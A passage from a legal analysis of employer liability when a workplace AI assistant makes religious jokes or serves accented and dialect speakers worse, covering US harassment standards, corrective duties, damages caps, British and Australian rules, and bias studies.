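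The third step is the weakest. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court described an employer as "directly liable for an employee's unlawful harassment if the employer was negligent". If an employer's negligence towards a victim of co-worker harassment is the employer's own wrong, Readler's reason for limiting negligence liability to harassment by agents fails. The EEOC makes this objection, and it is a good one. But *Vance* and *Ellerth* both concerned harassment by employees, so the Supreme Court could still adopt Readler's limit.

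### Whether Readler read Dunn correctly

Readler acknowledged that most appeals courts disagreed with him and wrote that his court did not "lose any sleep over standing nearly alone". He claimed support from one decision, *Dunn*. He quoted Easterbrook's statement that the right question was whether the hospital "intentionally created or tolerated unequal working conditions". He explained the result by saying that the hospital knew about Coy and chose to do nothing.

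The rest of the *Dunn* opinion does not fit this reading. Earlier, Easterbrook wrote that the employee must show the employer knew of the problem and "did not act reasonably to equalize working conditions". He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide, among other things, whether the hospital's response had been "feeble enough" to justify liability. A hospital that makes a feeble effort may sincerely expect it to work, so the test is one of negligence. Judge Rovner, who sat on the panel and agreed about this claim, wrote that the hospital could be liable for "its own negligence".

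Later Seventh Circuit judges have also treated *Dunn* as a negligence case. Amy Coney Barrett, now on the Supreme Court, did so in 2018 when she cited it in a case about a Costco customer who had harassed an employee. Readler quoted her statement that an employer is not vicariously liable for a customer's harassment, but left out her next statement, that the employer can be liable for its own negligence.

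The passages on reasonable care in *Dunn* show that Readler misread the case. They are better evidence against him than the rejection of Dunn's constitutional equal protection claim, although that may look stronger. Easterbrook rejected the claim because the hospital had put up with Coy despite his behaviour and not because of it, so it had not intentionally discriminated. But the hospital's liability under Title VII could still depend on intent as Readler defines it, because his "substantially certain" test is about awareness of the consequences. The constitutional test requires a discriminatory purpose, which mere awareness does not satisfy. A hospital could therefore lack that purpose and still be liable under his rule.

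### The dispute since Bivens

Sophia O'Neill managed a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and worked as a teaching assistant. She alleged that a male student hovered over her desk, blocked her way, and sent messages telling her that he loved her and asking her to stay at his home. When she reported him, the university removed him from the laboratory and drew up a safety plan. The plan allowed him to use the laboratory only when her co-manager was working and to speak to her only in an academic setting. O'Neill thought the plan too weak and did not return.

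On 31 October 2025 Judge Mark Kearney, of the federal trial court in Philadelphia, ruled for the university. He accepted that a jury could find the harassment severe or pervasive. But he adopted the intent standard because he predicted that the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, would do so. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) quotes the standard from his opinion. Bloomberg Government's *UPenn Win Charts New Test for Third-Party Harassment of Workers* (2025) describes the issue as an open question in that circuit. Kearney added that O'Neill would also lose under the negligence standard, because the university had acted promptly and appropriately.

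O'Neill appealed, and the EEOC supported her argument for a negligence standard but took no position on whether she should win. It filed its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* on 20 February 2026, four weeks after voting to rescind its harassment guidance. So the commission has kept its view of employers' liability for outsiders under new leadership. The National Employment Lawyers Association (2026), which represents workers' lawyers, and the National Women's Law Center filed a joint brief for O'Neill. They also argue for negligence, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Civil Rights Appellate Clinic files amicus brief in Third Circuit Court*.

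Readler had counted six appeals courts against him. The EEOC counts all eleven numbered circuits, including the Third because of *Weston v. Pennsylvania* (2001) and the Sixth itself because of *Slayton v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2000). In both cases, inmates had harassed prison staff. If the EEOC is right about *Slayton*, Readler's panel could not adopt a different rule, because a later panel cannot overrule an earlier one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a federation of businesses, replies that a colleague of the plaintiff in *Slayton* had encouraged the inmates, so the case was not purely about outsiders. It also points out that when Bivens asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear her case, no judge requested a vote.

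The Chamber makes a better point when it says that none of these courts compared the negligence standard with an intent standard and rejected intent. In the Eleventh Circuit, for instance, it found no case in which a party had argued for intent. The Chamber traces most of the decisions back to *Lockard* and the EEOC's 1980 guideline, which the EEOC issued without explaining how it followed from the statute. The EEOC replies that several of the courts never mentioned the guideline. The Chamber's history makes the reasoning in the eleven decisions less impressive, but the decisions still bind the trial judges below.

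The two sides also disagree about a rule that Easterbrook quoted from the Restatement of Agency, a scholarly summary of the common law. Under section 213(d), a business can be liable for negligently failing to prevent other people's wrongs "upon premises or with instrumentalities under his control". The EEOC says Readler overlooked this rule. The Chamber answers that the rule belongs to general tort law rather than agency law, as the Restatement's own commentary acknowledges, and that courts would struggle to sort harassment by where it happened and what was used to commit it. Some of O'Neill's complaint, for example, concerned messages the student sent in the middle of the night.

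A required AI tool would be easier to classify than a student's messages, because the company supplies it and decides who must use it. But section 213(d) covers wrongs "by persons", and it is not clear who that person would be when a model writes the joke.

The Supreme Court refused to hear *Bivens* on 20 April 2026. The Chamber takes this to mean the justices want to hear from other appeals courts first. FordHarrison's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review in Bivens v. Zep* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, suggests the justices may not expect the two standards to produce different results. Both explanations are guesses, because the Court gives no reasons for most refusals, and a refusal sets no precedent.

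The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the appeal, *O'Neill v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania* (2026), lists the case as pending, and no ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even when the Third Circuit rules, it may not decide which standard applies, because it could agree with Kearney that the university's response was good enough under either one. That would leave the courts without a clear example of a plaintiff who lost only because of the intent standard. Such cases may still arise, since Bloomberg Government's *Employer Liability for Clients’ Harassment Approaches High Court* notes that the choice of standard can decide whether a claim reaches a jury.

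### Four ways to classify a required tool

The claims handler could argue that the assistant's words are the company's own act, as a joke about Islam in the staff handbook would be. This would be convincing if a senior manager had written a system prompt telling the assistant to be irreverent about religion. In the ordinary case, the company only bought an assistant and required staff to use it, and that decision was not discriminatory at the time. But if the company keeps the requirement after she complains, it is making a new decision, knowing what the assistant does.

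She might instead argue that the assistant is the employer's legal agent. But a legal agent is a person or firm that has agreed to act for another and under its control, and software cannot agree to anything, including software sold as an "AI agent". Even if a court overlooked this, she might gain little in the Sixth Circuit, where agency matters because it attributes the harasser's intent to the employer. The assistant may have no intent, and although the vendor can sometimes be a legal agent, it probably did not intend to insult her either.

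An agent with a supervisor's powers would expose the company to more liability. Suppose the assistant also scores the handler's letters and the company cuts her bonus because of the score. The cut is the company's own official act, so she could challenge it without proving a hostile environment, as long as she could connect it to her religion.

A court might find it more natural to treat the vendor and its product as a third party, like a supplier's technician who comes into the office every day. The dispute over *Bivens* would then matter, because if the insurance company had offices in Chicago and Cleveland, two employees who received identical remarks from the same assistant could face different legal tests.

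The assistant is best classed as a condition of the premises, like the macaw or the warehouse music. A court that took this view would ask what conditions the company made her work in and what it did about them, without having to treat software as an employee or a visitor. Even the Chamber accepts that a hospital would be liable under *Bivens* if it knew about the macaw and kept sending women into the room. It objects only to liability for a bird whose habits the hospital did not know about.

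| How a court classifies the tool | Likely test in most circuits | Likely test in the Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's own act | Intent for the original decision; negligence for failing to fix a known fault | Intent |
| Legal agent | Negligence, or stricter if the tool has a supervisor's powers | The same, if the tool or vendor has an intent to pass up |
| Third party | Negligence | Intent |
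| Condition of the premises | Negligence | Intent |

In most circuits, then, the tool's classification should rarely decide the case. In the Sixth Circuit, however, an employee would have a reason to call the tool a legal agent, because only that label might spare her from proving the company's own intent, although it is the label that fits software worst.

### When abuse is "substantially certain"

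If the company changes nothing, the handler can expect about six more remarks in the following month. Assuming the remarks occur independently, the chance that she receives none is about one in 400. A company that has seen her screenshots and does nothing would struggle to deny that it was substantially certain more remarks would follow. It could still argue that it expected a few tasteless jokes and not a hostile environment, since Readler's test requires certainty about harassment, not just rudeness.

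Suppose instead that the company adds a line to the system prompt, and this removes nine in ten of the remarks. In any given month the handler will more likely than not see none, but she will still receive about seven a year. Under the intent standard the company would probably avoid liability, because it tried something and had reason to think it would work. Under the negligence standard a jury could ask whether anyone checked the results, and whether the company could reasonably have done more. The choice of standard is most likely to matter in cases like this, because most companies would try an easy, partial fix first.

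Published test results are weaker evidence of certainty than they appear. If a vendor reported one abusive remark in every 100,000 replies, a firm with 1,000 employees could be practically sure that some of them would see one within a year, although any particular employee probably would not. A company that builds a skyscraper can likewise be nearly sure that somebody will get hurt, but courts do not usually conclude that it intended the injury.

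A test would be much more damaging if it showed who receives the abuse. Suppose a test found that a model mocks religion in one of every 50 scheduling requests that mention Friday prayers. An employer that has read this result, and whose Muslim staff use the model to arrange their calendars, can predict both the abuse and its victims. The intent standard depends on what the employer actually believed, so somebody at the company must have read the result. Under the negligence standard, an unopened report that came with the product might be enough, because the company should have known what was in it. The employer could still object that the researchers tested a different version or used prompts written to provoke the model.

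Earlier complaints warn an employer only if they concern the same kind of conduct. O'Neill argued that previous complaints about the student should have warned the university. According to Legal Newsline, the argument failed because the only woman among those who had complained said she could not describe his behaviour as sex-based. By the same reasoning, fifty reports that an assistant is curt or invents policy numbers would not warn the insurance company that it mocks Islam, though one report of such mockery from another Muslim employee might. Complaints from the vendor's other customers would help the handler only if her employer knew or should have known about them.

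The employer's own records sharpen the difference between the two standards. A company that stores its assistant's replies may have hundreds of abusive remarks that nobody has read. Under the negligence standard, the handler could argue that the company should have looked, at least after the first complaint. Under the intent standard, an unread remark is no evidence of what the company believed, so the company is safer if it never searches. The EEOC warns that the intent standard rewards employers who "see no evil, hear no evil". The Chamber answers that no business can monitor thousands of customers. That is a fair point about customers, but a company can search stored text for jokes about Islam far more easily.

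## What the employer must do, and what failing to act costs

Once the claims handler has sent her screenshots to the personnel department, the insurance company must act promptly on the jokes. Title VII requires it to correct her working conditions, not the model. It can usually do that cheaply for one employee, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to act but only a weak reason to press the vendor for a fix.

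### Who has to know

An employer has notice of harassment when someone responsible for reporting or stopping it knows or should know about it. The EEOC's 2024 *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* has been rescinded, but it is still the most detailed account of these rules, and most of it summarises court decisions. A complaint needs no special wording, and a colleague can make it on someone else's behalf. It must identify something that might be harassment, and a screenshot of a joke about Friday prayers would do that.

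Complaints about software can easily go to the wrong people. An employee who sees an offensive reply from an AI tool may click a thumbs-down button, which probably sends the complaint to the vendor, or tell the IT help desk, where a technician logs it as a bug. The company could then argue that nobody responsible for handling harassment knew. In response, the employee could cite *EEOC v. Village at Hamilton Pointe*, a Seventh Circuit decision about a care home. According to *Very Helpful Guidance on Harassment Claims from the Seventh Circuit!*, a summary by the law firm Shawe Rosenthal, a complaint to a non-manager can count if the official channel is unclear and the employee reasonably believes that this person can pass it on to someone with authority. A harassment policy that never mentions AI tools leaves the channel for complaints about them unclear.

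An employer can also have notice without any complaint, if the harassment is so common or so public that managers should have seen it. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Arkansas, Missouri and five other states, applied this rule narrowly in a recent case (Maatman, Alberty and Bohan, 2026, *Eighth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict For Employer In Racial Harassment Case*). A technician at Sun Chemical, an ink manufacturer, screamed a racial slur three times at a Black colleague, and the company suspended him for five days without pay. The EEOC argued that the company should have prevented the outburst, because he had said the slur to another Black employee before and sometimes used it in conversation. The court held that one earlier incident did not reveal ongoing harassment, and that nobody had reported the conversations.

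The insurance company could rely on this decision if it had heard of only one joke before the handler's complaint. But the court excused Sun Chemical's mild reprimand for the first incident partly because the technician had worked there for three decades without a history of harassment, and nobody can point to a comparable record for an assistant. If the IT department can get the joke again by repeating the request, the company knows much more than Sun Chemical did about whether the conduct will recur.

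### Two weeks at a restaurant

Whether a response was prompt and adequate depends on small details, and the EEOC's lawsuit against Brinker, the owner of the restaurant chain Chili's, supplies them almost day by day. The EEOC's *Opening Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Plaintiff-Appellant* concerns a 32-year-old cook in Benton, Arkansas. The EEOC alleges that he sexually assaulted or harassed four girls aged 16 and 17 who worked with him in early 2021. The brief gives one side's account, though much of the chronology comes from time sheets, texts and emails:

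- *16 April.* One girl told a shift leader, who told the general manager that night or the next morning.
- *18 April.* Two others told managers that they were afraid to work with the cook. The general manager sent him home.
- *20 April.* The general manager emailed the company's investigators, let the cook return and promised to put him on opposite shifts from the girls. An investigator called or texted two of them but reached neither properly.
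- *21 April to 3 May.* The investigator made no further attempt. The cook worked several shifts alongside the girls, and managers told them to find their own cover if they objected.
- *4 and 5 May.* The investigator tried again, got answers the same day and recommended dismissal. The company fired the cook.

Brinker won in the trial court in September 2025. The judge found that the girls had not shown a hostile environment, that the manager's four-day delay was reasonable, and that the company's response had worked because the cook stopped touching the girls and making sexual remarks. Bloomberg Law's *Chili's Fights Off EEOC's Sex Harassment, Hostile Workplace Case* (2025) reports that the judge also saw no evidence that the company had known of harassment and failed to intervene. Law360's *EEOC v. Brinker International Payroll Company LP, et al* reports that Brinker argues on appeal that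 it is not liable because it shut the conduct down. In its reply, the EEOC (2026) says the physical harassment stopped by luck. It relies on a Seventh Circuit ruling that an employer can be liable even if harassment stops by luck, and can escape liability if harassment recurs despite its best efforts.

The EEOC's best point is that the manager promised to keep the cook and the girls apart, but they still shared shifts. Even the trial judge called the efforts to separate them "less than ideal". The two-week gap in the investigation is also hard to defend, since both girls the investigator contacted on 4 May cooperated at once. The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

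The same two mistakes are easy to make with an AI tool. If the insurance company opened a ticket with the vendor, told the handler to keep using the assistant and waited two weeks for an answer, she could expect about three more remarks in the meantime. The company would do better to let her stop using it on the day she complains.

### Correcting a tool

Courts expect an employer to take corrective action that is reasonably likely to stop the harassment and proportionate to its seriousness. An employer can start by warning an employee and move on to suspension or dismissal. A warning has no effect on a model, but the employer has other options.

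The company should report the fault to the vendor, but the fault will remain until the vendor acts. In the meantime, the company can quickly add a line to the system prompt, which applies to everyone who works there. A filter can block replies that mention a user's religion, but it would also block some legitimate ones, such as a letter about damage to a mosque. The company can also switch off the scheduling feature, give the handler a different assistant, or withdraw the tool. A court would probably not demand withdrawal as a first response to a dozen jokes, just as the Eighth Circuit did not expect Sun Chemical to fire its technician after one incident.

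The company can test a correction to software far more thoroughly than it can test a colleague's promise to behave. The handler has been getting about one offensive remark in every 140 replies. If a technician changes the prompt, tries ten requests and sees nothing wrong, that is almost no evidence of a fix, because ten replies in a row would have been clean 93% of the time before the change. After 1,000 clean replies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 330, or 30 remarks a year for someone who gets 10,000 replies. After 10,000 clean replies, the plausible maximum falls to about three a year. At a cent per reply, that test would cost $100. It should run under the handler's own account, in case her name or the assistant's saved notes about her trigger the remarks.

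If she gets another joke after all this, the company is not automatically liable, but it needs to respond again, and more firmly. If it has already tried a prompt and then a filter, it has few reasonable options left except taking her off the tool or getting the vendor to fix it.

### What the chat logs prove

In a typical harassment case, the parties disagree about what someone said. When an AI tool makes the remarks, the log usually contains the exact words, the time, the account and the preceding request. It can also show how often the remarks occurred and, if someone recorded the date the company changed the prompt, whether they became rarer afterwards.

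Evidence that a manager knew about the remarks usually has to come from other records, such as the employee's complaint, the help-desk ticket and emails to the vendor. In the *Brinker* case, the general manager declared that nobody had come forward before 18 April, but he had admitted in his deposition that the shift leader had told him before then.

Extracts can also mislead. One of the girls in Arkansas texted that she would take a shift even if the cook was working. The trial judge took this to mean that she did not mind. The EEOC replies that managers were already putting her on shifts with him, and that four days earlier she had told them she was happy to work only if he was not there. The handler should therefore save whole conversations instead of cropped screenshots. She should do so soon, because some products delete chats after a set period. Her chats contain policyholders' details,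 so forwarding them to a private email address would give the company a legitimate reason to discipline her. Sending them to the personnel department avoids this and proves that she gave the company notice.

### Retaliation

Title VII protects the handler from punishment for complaining, even if the jokes turn out not to be serious enough for a harassment claim. She needs only a reasonable belief that she was opposing something unlawful. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employee complained about a single crude remark, and the Supreme Court held that no reasonable person could have thought it broke the law. An employee who complains after one bad reply from an AI tool may therefore have no protection. The handler is much safer if she complains after a dozen, although the company might argue that nobody could reasonably believe software can harass, since no court has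 said it can.

Punishment short of dismissal can still be unlawful retaliation. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the test is whether the employer's action might deter a reasonable worker from complaining. The EEOC believes some trial judges still mistakenly apply a stricter test. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes an appeal about an occupational therapy assistant who had reported a colleague for sexual harassment. Her employer ended her job eleven days before she planned to leave, but paid her for those days. The EEOC argued that the trial judge should have asked whether this was "materially adverse", not whether it significantly changed her employment status.

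An employer can retaliate through the way it corrects the problem. Suppose the company lets the handler write her letters without the AI assistant but keeps her target at 30 letters a day, which her colleagues meet only with the assistant's help. She misses the target and loses her bonus. Although the company meant to protect her, it has left her worse off for complaining, and a court could treat that as retaliation. The safe course is to lower the target or give her a different assistant that works just as well.

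The employee is still responsible for her own conduct. Sun Chemical gave the Black technician a written warning for swearing during the confrontation. An employee who types abuse back at the assistant should assume someone will eventually read it.

### Why the model may stay the same

Moving the handler to another assistant would probably satisfy the law. In *Hamilton Pointe*, the Seventh Circuit accepted that physical separation can sometimes be enough to correct harassment. Once she stops using the old assistant, she no longer sees its jokes. But the vendor may never learn why one user in a thousand stopped logging in.

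An employer can narrow the correction only so far. *Hamilton Pointe* also concerned residents who did not want Black carers, and the court said that an employer may not assign staff by race even to keep them away from hostile residents. By the same reasoning, the insurance company could not take every Muslim employee off the assistant. It could tell all staff that anyone who has received offensive replies may ask for an alternative, which resembles one of the court's suggestions for the care home. If the company knows that the fault affects all ten of its Muslim employees, it cannot protect only the one who complained. The EEOC's old guidance was explicit about this.

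A better system prompt would meet both requirements because it applies to everyone without sorting them by religion. The company needs the vendor's help only if its own measures fail and the tool is too deeply built into the claims system to remove.

### How much the handler could win

Congress capped the damages for intentional discrimination under Title VII in 1991. The limits are in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* and depend on the size of the employer:

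| Number of employees | Maximum per claimant |
|---|---|
| 15–100 | $50,000 |
| 101–200 | $100,000 |
| 201–500 | $200,000 |
| More than 500 | $300,000 |

Each figure covers compensatory and punitive damages combined. Compensatory damages are for harm such as emotional pain and future financial losses. Punitive damages are a penalty, and to receive them the claimant must show that the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to her rights. An employer that ignored a clear complaint would be at greater risk of punitive damages than one that tried to fix the problem and failed.

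The judge does not tell the jury about the caps, so its award can be far above what the employer ends up paying. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reports that a jury awarded more than $36 million against Werner Enterprises, a haulage company that had refused to hire a deaf driver. The judge cut this to $300,000 and added $35,682 in lost wages.

Back pay is not subject to the caps, so an employee can recover lost wages in addition to the capped damages. The handler could claim back pay only if she lost pay or her job. If she resigned, she would have to prove that conditions were so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave, and a dozen jokes would probably not be enough. An employee who wins may also recover her legal fees, according to LegalMatch's *Federal Caps on Employment Discrimination Lawsuits*. These fees can exceed the damages.

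Race claims can avoid the caps on damages because section 1981, a separate federal law on equal rights in making contracts, covers race and ethnicity and has no limit on damages. A Black employee whose assistant produced racist slurs could in principle win millions from a company that owed the Muslim handler at most $300,000 plus fees and back pay. If some of the jokes were about the handler's Arab or South Asian ancestry, she might be able to use section 1981 too. But section 1981 requires proof of intentional discrimination, which is difficult when the words come from software. State law may also allow larger awards, such as Carranza's $4 million in California.

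Inflation has more than halved the real value of the caps since 1991. *Equal Remedies Act of 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from Rep. Suzanne Bonamici's office on a Democratic bill to abolish the caps, argues that this has made discrimination cheaper every year.

### What it would cost to do nothing

A rough calculation shows how the company might compare its options. None of the following figures comes from data on AI cases, because there are none. Suppose that the company has 1,000 employees and ignores the handler's complaint, and that:

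- there is a 20% chance that she sues;
- defending the lawsuit costs $100,000 on average;
- she has a 15% chance of winning, since her legal theory is new;
- if she wins, the company pays $150,000 in damages, half the cap, and $200,000 for her lawyers.

The expected cost of a lawsuit is then $100,000 + 0.15 × $350,000 = $152,500. Multiplying by the 20% chance that she sues gives $30,500. The calculation leaves out bad publicity, staff who leave, and settlements, which would probably fall in the same general range.

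The alternatives cost roughly as follows, if an IT worker's time costs $100 an hour and other employees' time costs $50:

| Response | Main assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt and test it | 12 hours of IT work, 10,000 test replies | $1,300 |
| Give the handler another assistant | $500 licence, 30 hours of checks | $3,500 |
| Let her work without one | She loses half an hour a day | $6,250 |
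| Replace the assistant for everyone | Four hours' retraining each, $100,000 for purchase and setup | $300,000 |

Each of the first three options costs much less than ignoring her. Replacing the assistant costs about ten times as much as ignoring her, so the risk of her lawsuit alone would not justify it. If all ten Muslim employees had claims as strong as hers, the expected cost of doing nothing would be about $305,000, just enough to justify a replacement. In practice it would be less, because the company could defend ten similar claims together. Even if it faced all ten claims, the company would try the $1,300 option first.

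Different assumptions do not change the order much. If she were twice as likely to sue and twice as likely to win, the expected cost of doing nothing would be $82,000. With the original chances but an award of $4 million instead of $150,000, it would be $146,000. Either figure strengthens the case for fixing the problem for the handler, but neither would cover the cost of a new tool.

The caps also affect the expected cost less than their size suggests. If the handler always won the maximum, the expected cost would be $35,000 for a company with 1,000 employees and $27,500 for one with 60, although the maximum is six times higher for the larger company. Most of what a lawsuit adds to the company's costs is its own legal bills, which it pays even if it wins.

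Settlements with the EEOC can be larger, partly because the agency can sue on behalf of several workers at once. One restaurant operator paid $270,000 over crude comments and groping by employees and customers (Hoff, 2026, *Applebee's Franchisee Settles EEOC Sex Harassment Suit*). An Italian restaurant chain paid $3 million in a case about a supervisor (Hoff, 2026, *Restaurant Co. To Pay $3M To End EEOC Sex Harassment Suit*). A fault in an AI assistant that affects every Muslim user could produce a group of claimants, but the EEOC brings so few lawsuits that most companies would not worry much about this risk.

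### Duties before anyone complains

These duties arise once someone complains, or at least once there is something managers should have noticed. American employers also have some duty to prevent harassment, but its extent is in dispute. In the *Brinker* case, the EEOC argues that the restaurant was negligent from the start because it gave new teenage staff about twenty minutes to read more than twenty policies and never explained them. The trial judge held that the company had no duty to prevent harassment, only to respond to it. That is hard to reconcile with *Vance*, in which the Supreme Court said that an employer's failure to monitor the workplace or provide a complaints system can be evidence of negligence. Even if the EEOC is right, no court has yet required an employer to test an AI tool for abuse before giving it to staff.

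Since 26 October 2024, British employers have had to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. On 30 October 2026 this became "all reasonable steps", according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026). On the same day, employers became liable for harassment by third parties, such as customers, unless they have taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Brightmine's *Liability for third-party harassment and duty to take all reasonable steps*, the third-party rule covers every kind of harassment under the Equality Act 2010, the main British discrimination statute, so it includes harassment related to religion. The law firm BCLP points out that an employer can be liable for the first incident, even if it knew nothing about it.

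An earlier British rule on harassment by third parties lasted from 2008 to 2013 and led to only two tribunal rulings, according to the UK government. The version in the 2010 Act applied only if the employer knew of at least two previous incidents, so the new rule may be used more often.

The claims handler would find some parts of British law easier. It defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile or offensive environment. She would not have to show that the jokes were severe or pervasive, as American law requires, or that anyone meant them to offend. Tribunal awards for discrimination are also uncapped.

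Her difficulty would be the word "person". Michael Crowther, of the law firm Wrigleys Solicitors, considered this problem before Parliament passed the new rules. In *Will Employers Be Liable For Harassment By An AI Tool* (2025), he argues that if an employee uses AI to draft an offensive letter and sends it, the employee has done the harassing and the employer can be liable as usual. If a chatbot produces the remark by itself, he argues, no person has harassed anyone, so the employer has nothing to be liable for. He also doubts that the supplier could count as the harasser, because making or selling a tool is not the unwanted conduct.

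The new law does not remove this obstacle. Section 21 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* defines a third party as "a person" other than the employer or one of its employees. A company is a person in British law, so a vendor can be a third party. But the handler would still have to show that the vendor harassed her. The duty to prevent sexual harassment has the same weakness because it also depends on the Equality Act's definition of harassment.

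She could try to avoid the problem by arguing that the employer itself is the person harassing her, and that its unwanted conduct is making her use the assistant after she complained. This is a better argument than treating the software as a harasser, but the case law is not encouraging. In *Bessong v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2019), a patient racially abused a nurse. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the hospital trust's failure to prevent the abuse was not itself harassment, because the failure was not related to race. The insurance company would say that it requires everyone to use the assistant, for reasons unrelated to Islam. She could reply that ordering her to use a tool known to mock her faith is more than a failure to act.

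Crowther suggests that health and safety law may suit AI tools better than employment law. It deals with avoidable risks to people at work, including risks to their mental health, and it applies as naturally to equipment as to people. But a regulator enforces its general duties, and is more likely to act on dangerous machinery than on tasteless jokes.

Australia has gone further on prevention, but only in its sex discrimination law. In 2022 its parliament added a positive duty to the Sex Discrimination Act 1984. Employers must take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate, as far as possible, sexual harassment, sex discrimination and workplace environments that are hostile on the ground of sex. Since December 2023, the Australian Human Rights Commission has been able to investigate and issue compliance notices without a worker's complaint.

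An Australian insurer that introduced an AI assistant could therefore face questions about whether it had checked for sexist replies, how staff could report them and what it had asked the supplier. Jokes about Islam would fall outside this duty, but an insurer that has to test for sexist replies could also test requests that mention Friday prayers with almost no extra work.

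## Unequal performance, disability and religious objections

An AI tool can give some employees worse help than others without saying anything offensive. Suppose the insurance company also employs loss adjusters, who inspect damaged buildings and must dictate their reports to a voice assistant. One of them speaks English with a Mandarin accent, and the assistant misunderstands her more often than it does her colleagues, so she spends longer correcting her reports. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls such gaps quality-of-service harms and warns that they could lead to unequal wages as employers build language models into work.

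Harassment law does not help her. She would have to argue that the company treats her worse because of her national origin, or that its rule about the assistant has an unequal effect. Employees with disabilities or religious objections can also ask for an exception.

### Speech

The evidence of unequal performance is clearest for speech. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of recordings. The systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so word choice did not explain it. Metzger and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. The gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking, according to *Disentangling Phonological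 and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026).

Newer assistants that answer spoken questions also have a gap. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) gives the share of questions that two of them answered correctly:

| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
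| Spanish-accented | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin-accented | 88.1% | 89.8% |

With either model, Mandarin-accented speakers get nearly twice as many wrong answers as General American speakers, even though the differences look small. If the adjuster uses gpt-realtime-2 for 40 requests a day, and each wrong answer wastes three minutes of her time, she loses about seven minutes more a day than a colleague with a General American accent, or more than 28 hours over 250 working days.

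### Text

For text, the best-known study is by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who showed several models, including GPT-4, pairs of tweets in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers. The models associated African American English with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and crime. This would matter if an employer used such a model to assess its staff, but the study did not measure how well the models help their users. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, also point out that the people who rewrote the tweets in standard English often took out the swearing, so the models may have been reacting partly to that.

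Harvey and colleagues directly measured how helpful Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, was by asking it 720 questions. When they asked about a particular product in the form "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong 6% of the time. When they left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, it failed 69% of the time, usually by searching for other jackets. This gap would be serious in a tool that employees had to use, but it came from one grammatical pattern, which Amazon could train the assistant to handle.

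*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when questions were in African American or Singaporean English. The figure overstates the problem because it covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy could only fall.

A model may also get information about the user from a profile. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,055 programming problems, with and without a description of the developer. The 18 descriptions varied in nationality, gender and experience. All of them lowered the model's score, but only one drop was statistically significant. With the description of a junior, non-binary Indian developer, the model solved 64.0% of the problems, against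 67.6% with no description. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better with every description than without one.

Discrimination law would compare these groups with each other, and they differ little. The Gemini scores average 66.1% for men and 66.0% for women, so a woman who had to use this model would have no case on those numbers. The model did tend to open with "Namaste" or "Olá" when it knew the user's nationality, which she might find annoying.

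A model's bias can also depend on how it learns about a user's identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small models refused more requests when the user said he was Black, but fewer when he wrote in African American English. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements of identity produced stronger bias than subtler cues. An employer that tests its assistant with invented profiles could therefore miss a problem that appears when real employees type in their own way. These text studies also used models older or smaller than the best ones on sale by late 2026, so they provide little evidence of how large the gaps are now.

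### Worse treatment that nobody chose

The adjuster's lost time might have been too minor for a discrimination claim before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, alleged that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a take-home car and a regular schedule. The lower courts required her to show a "materially significant disadvantage", but the Supreme Court held that she needed to show only "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of her employment. The adjuster can probably show some harm if she has to make up 28 hours in her own time or misses a target that affects her bonus.

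She would find it much harder to prove discriminatory intent, which she must still do after *Muldrow*, as the law firm Orrick (2024) points out. Nobody chose the assistant because it mishears Mandarin speakers. Once she complained, the company would know about the problem, but it could still say that it kept the assistant in spite of the effect on her, not because of it. This leaves her worse off than the claims handler, who in most circuits has to prove only negligence.

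An employee would have a better argument if the employer gave the tool her identity as an input. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination, although the employer had no hostility to women. If the insurance company put each employee's nationality in the system prompt, and the assistant then gave Indian staff poorer answers, *Manhart* would be a useful precedent. The comparison is imperfect because the employer in *Manhart* knew how its formula treated women, while the insurance company might have added nationality only to get the date format right.

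### A neutral rule with an unequal effect

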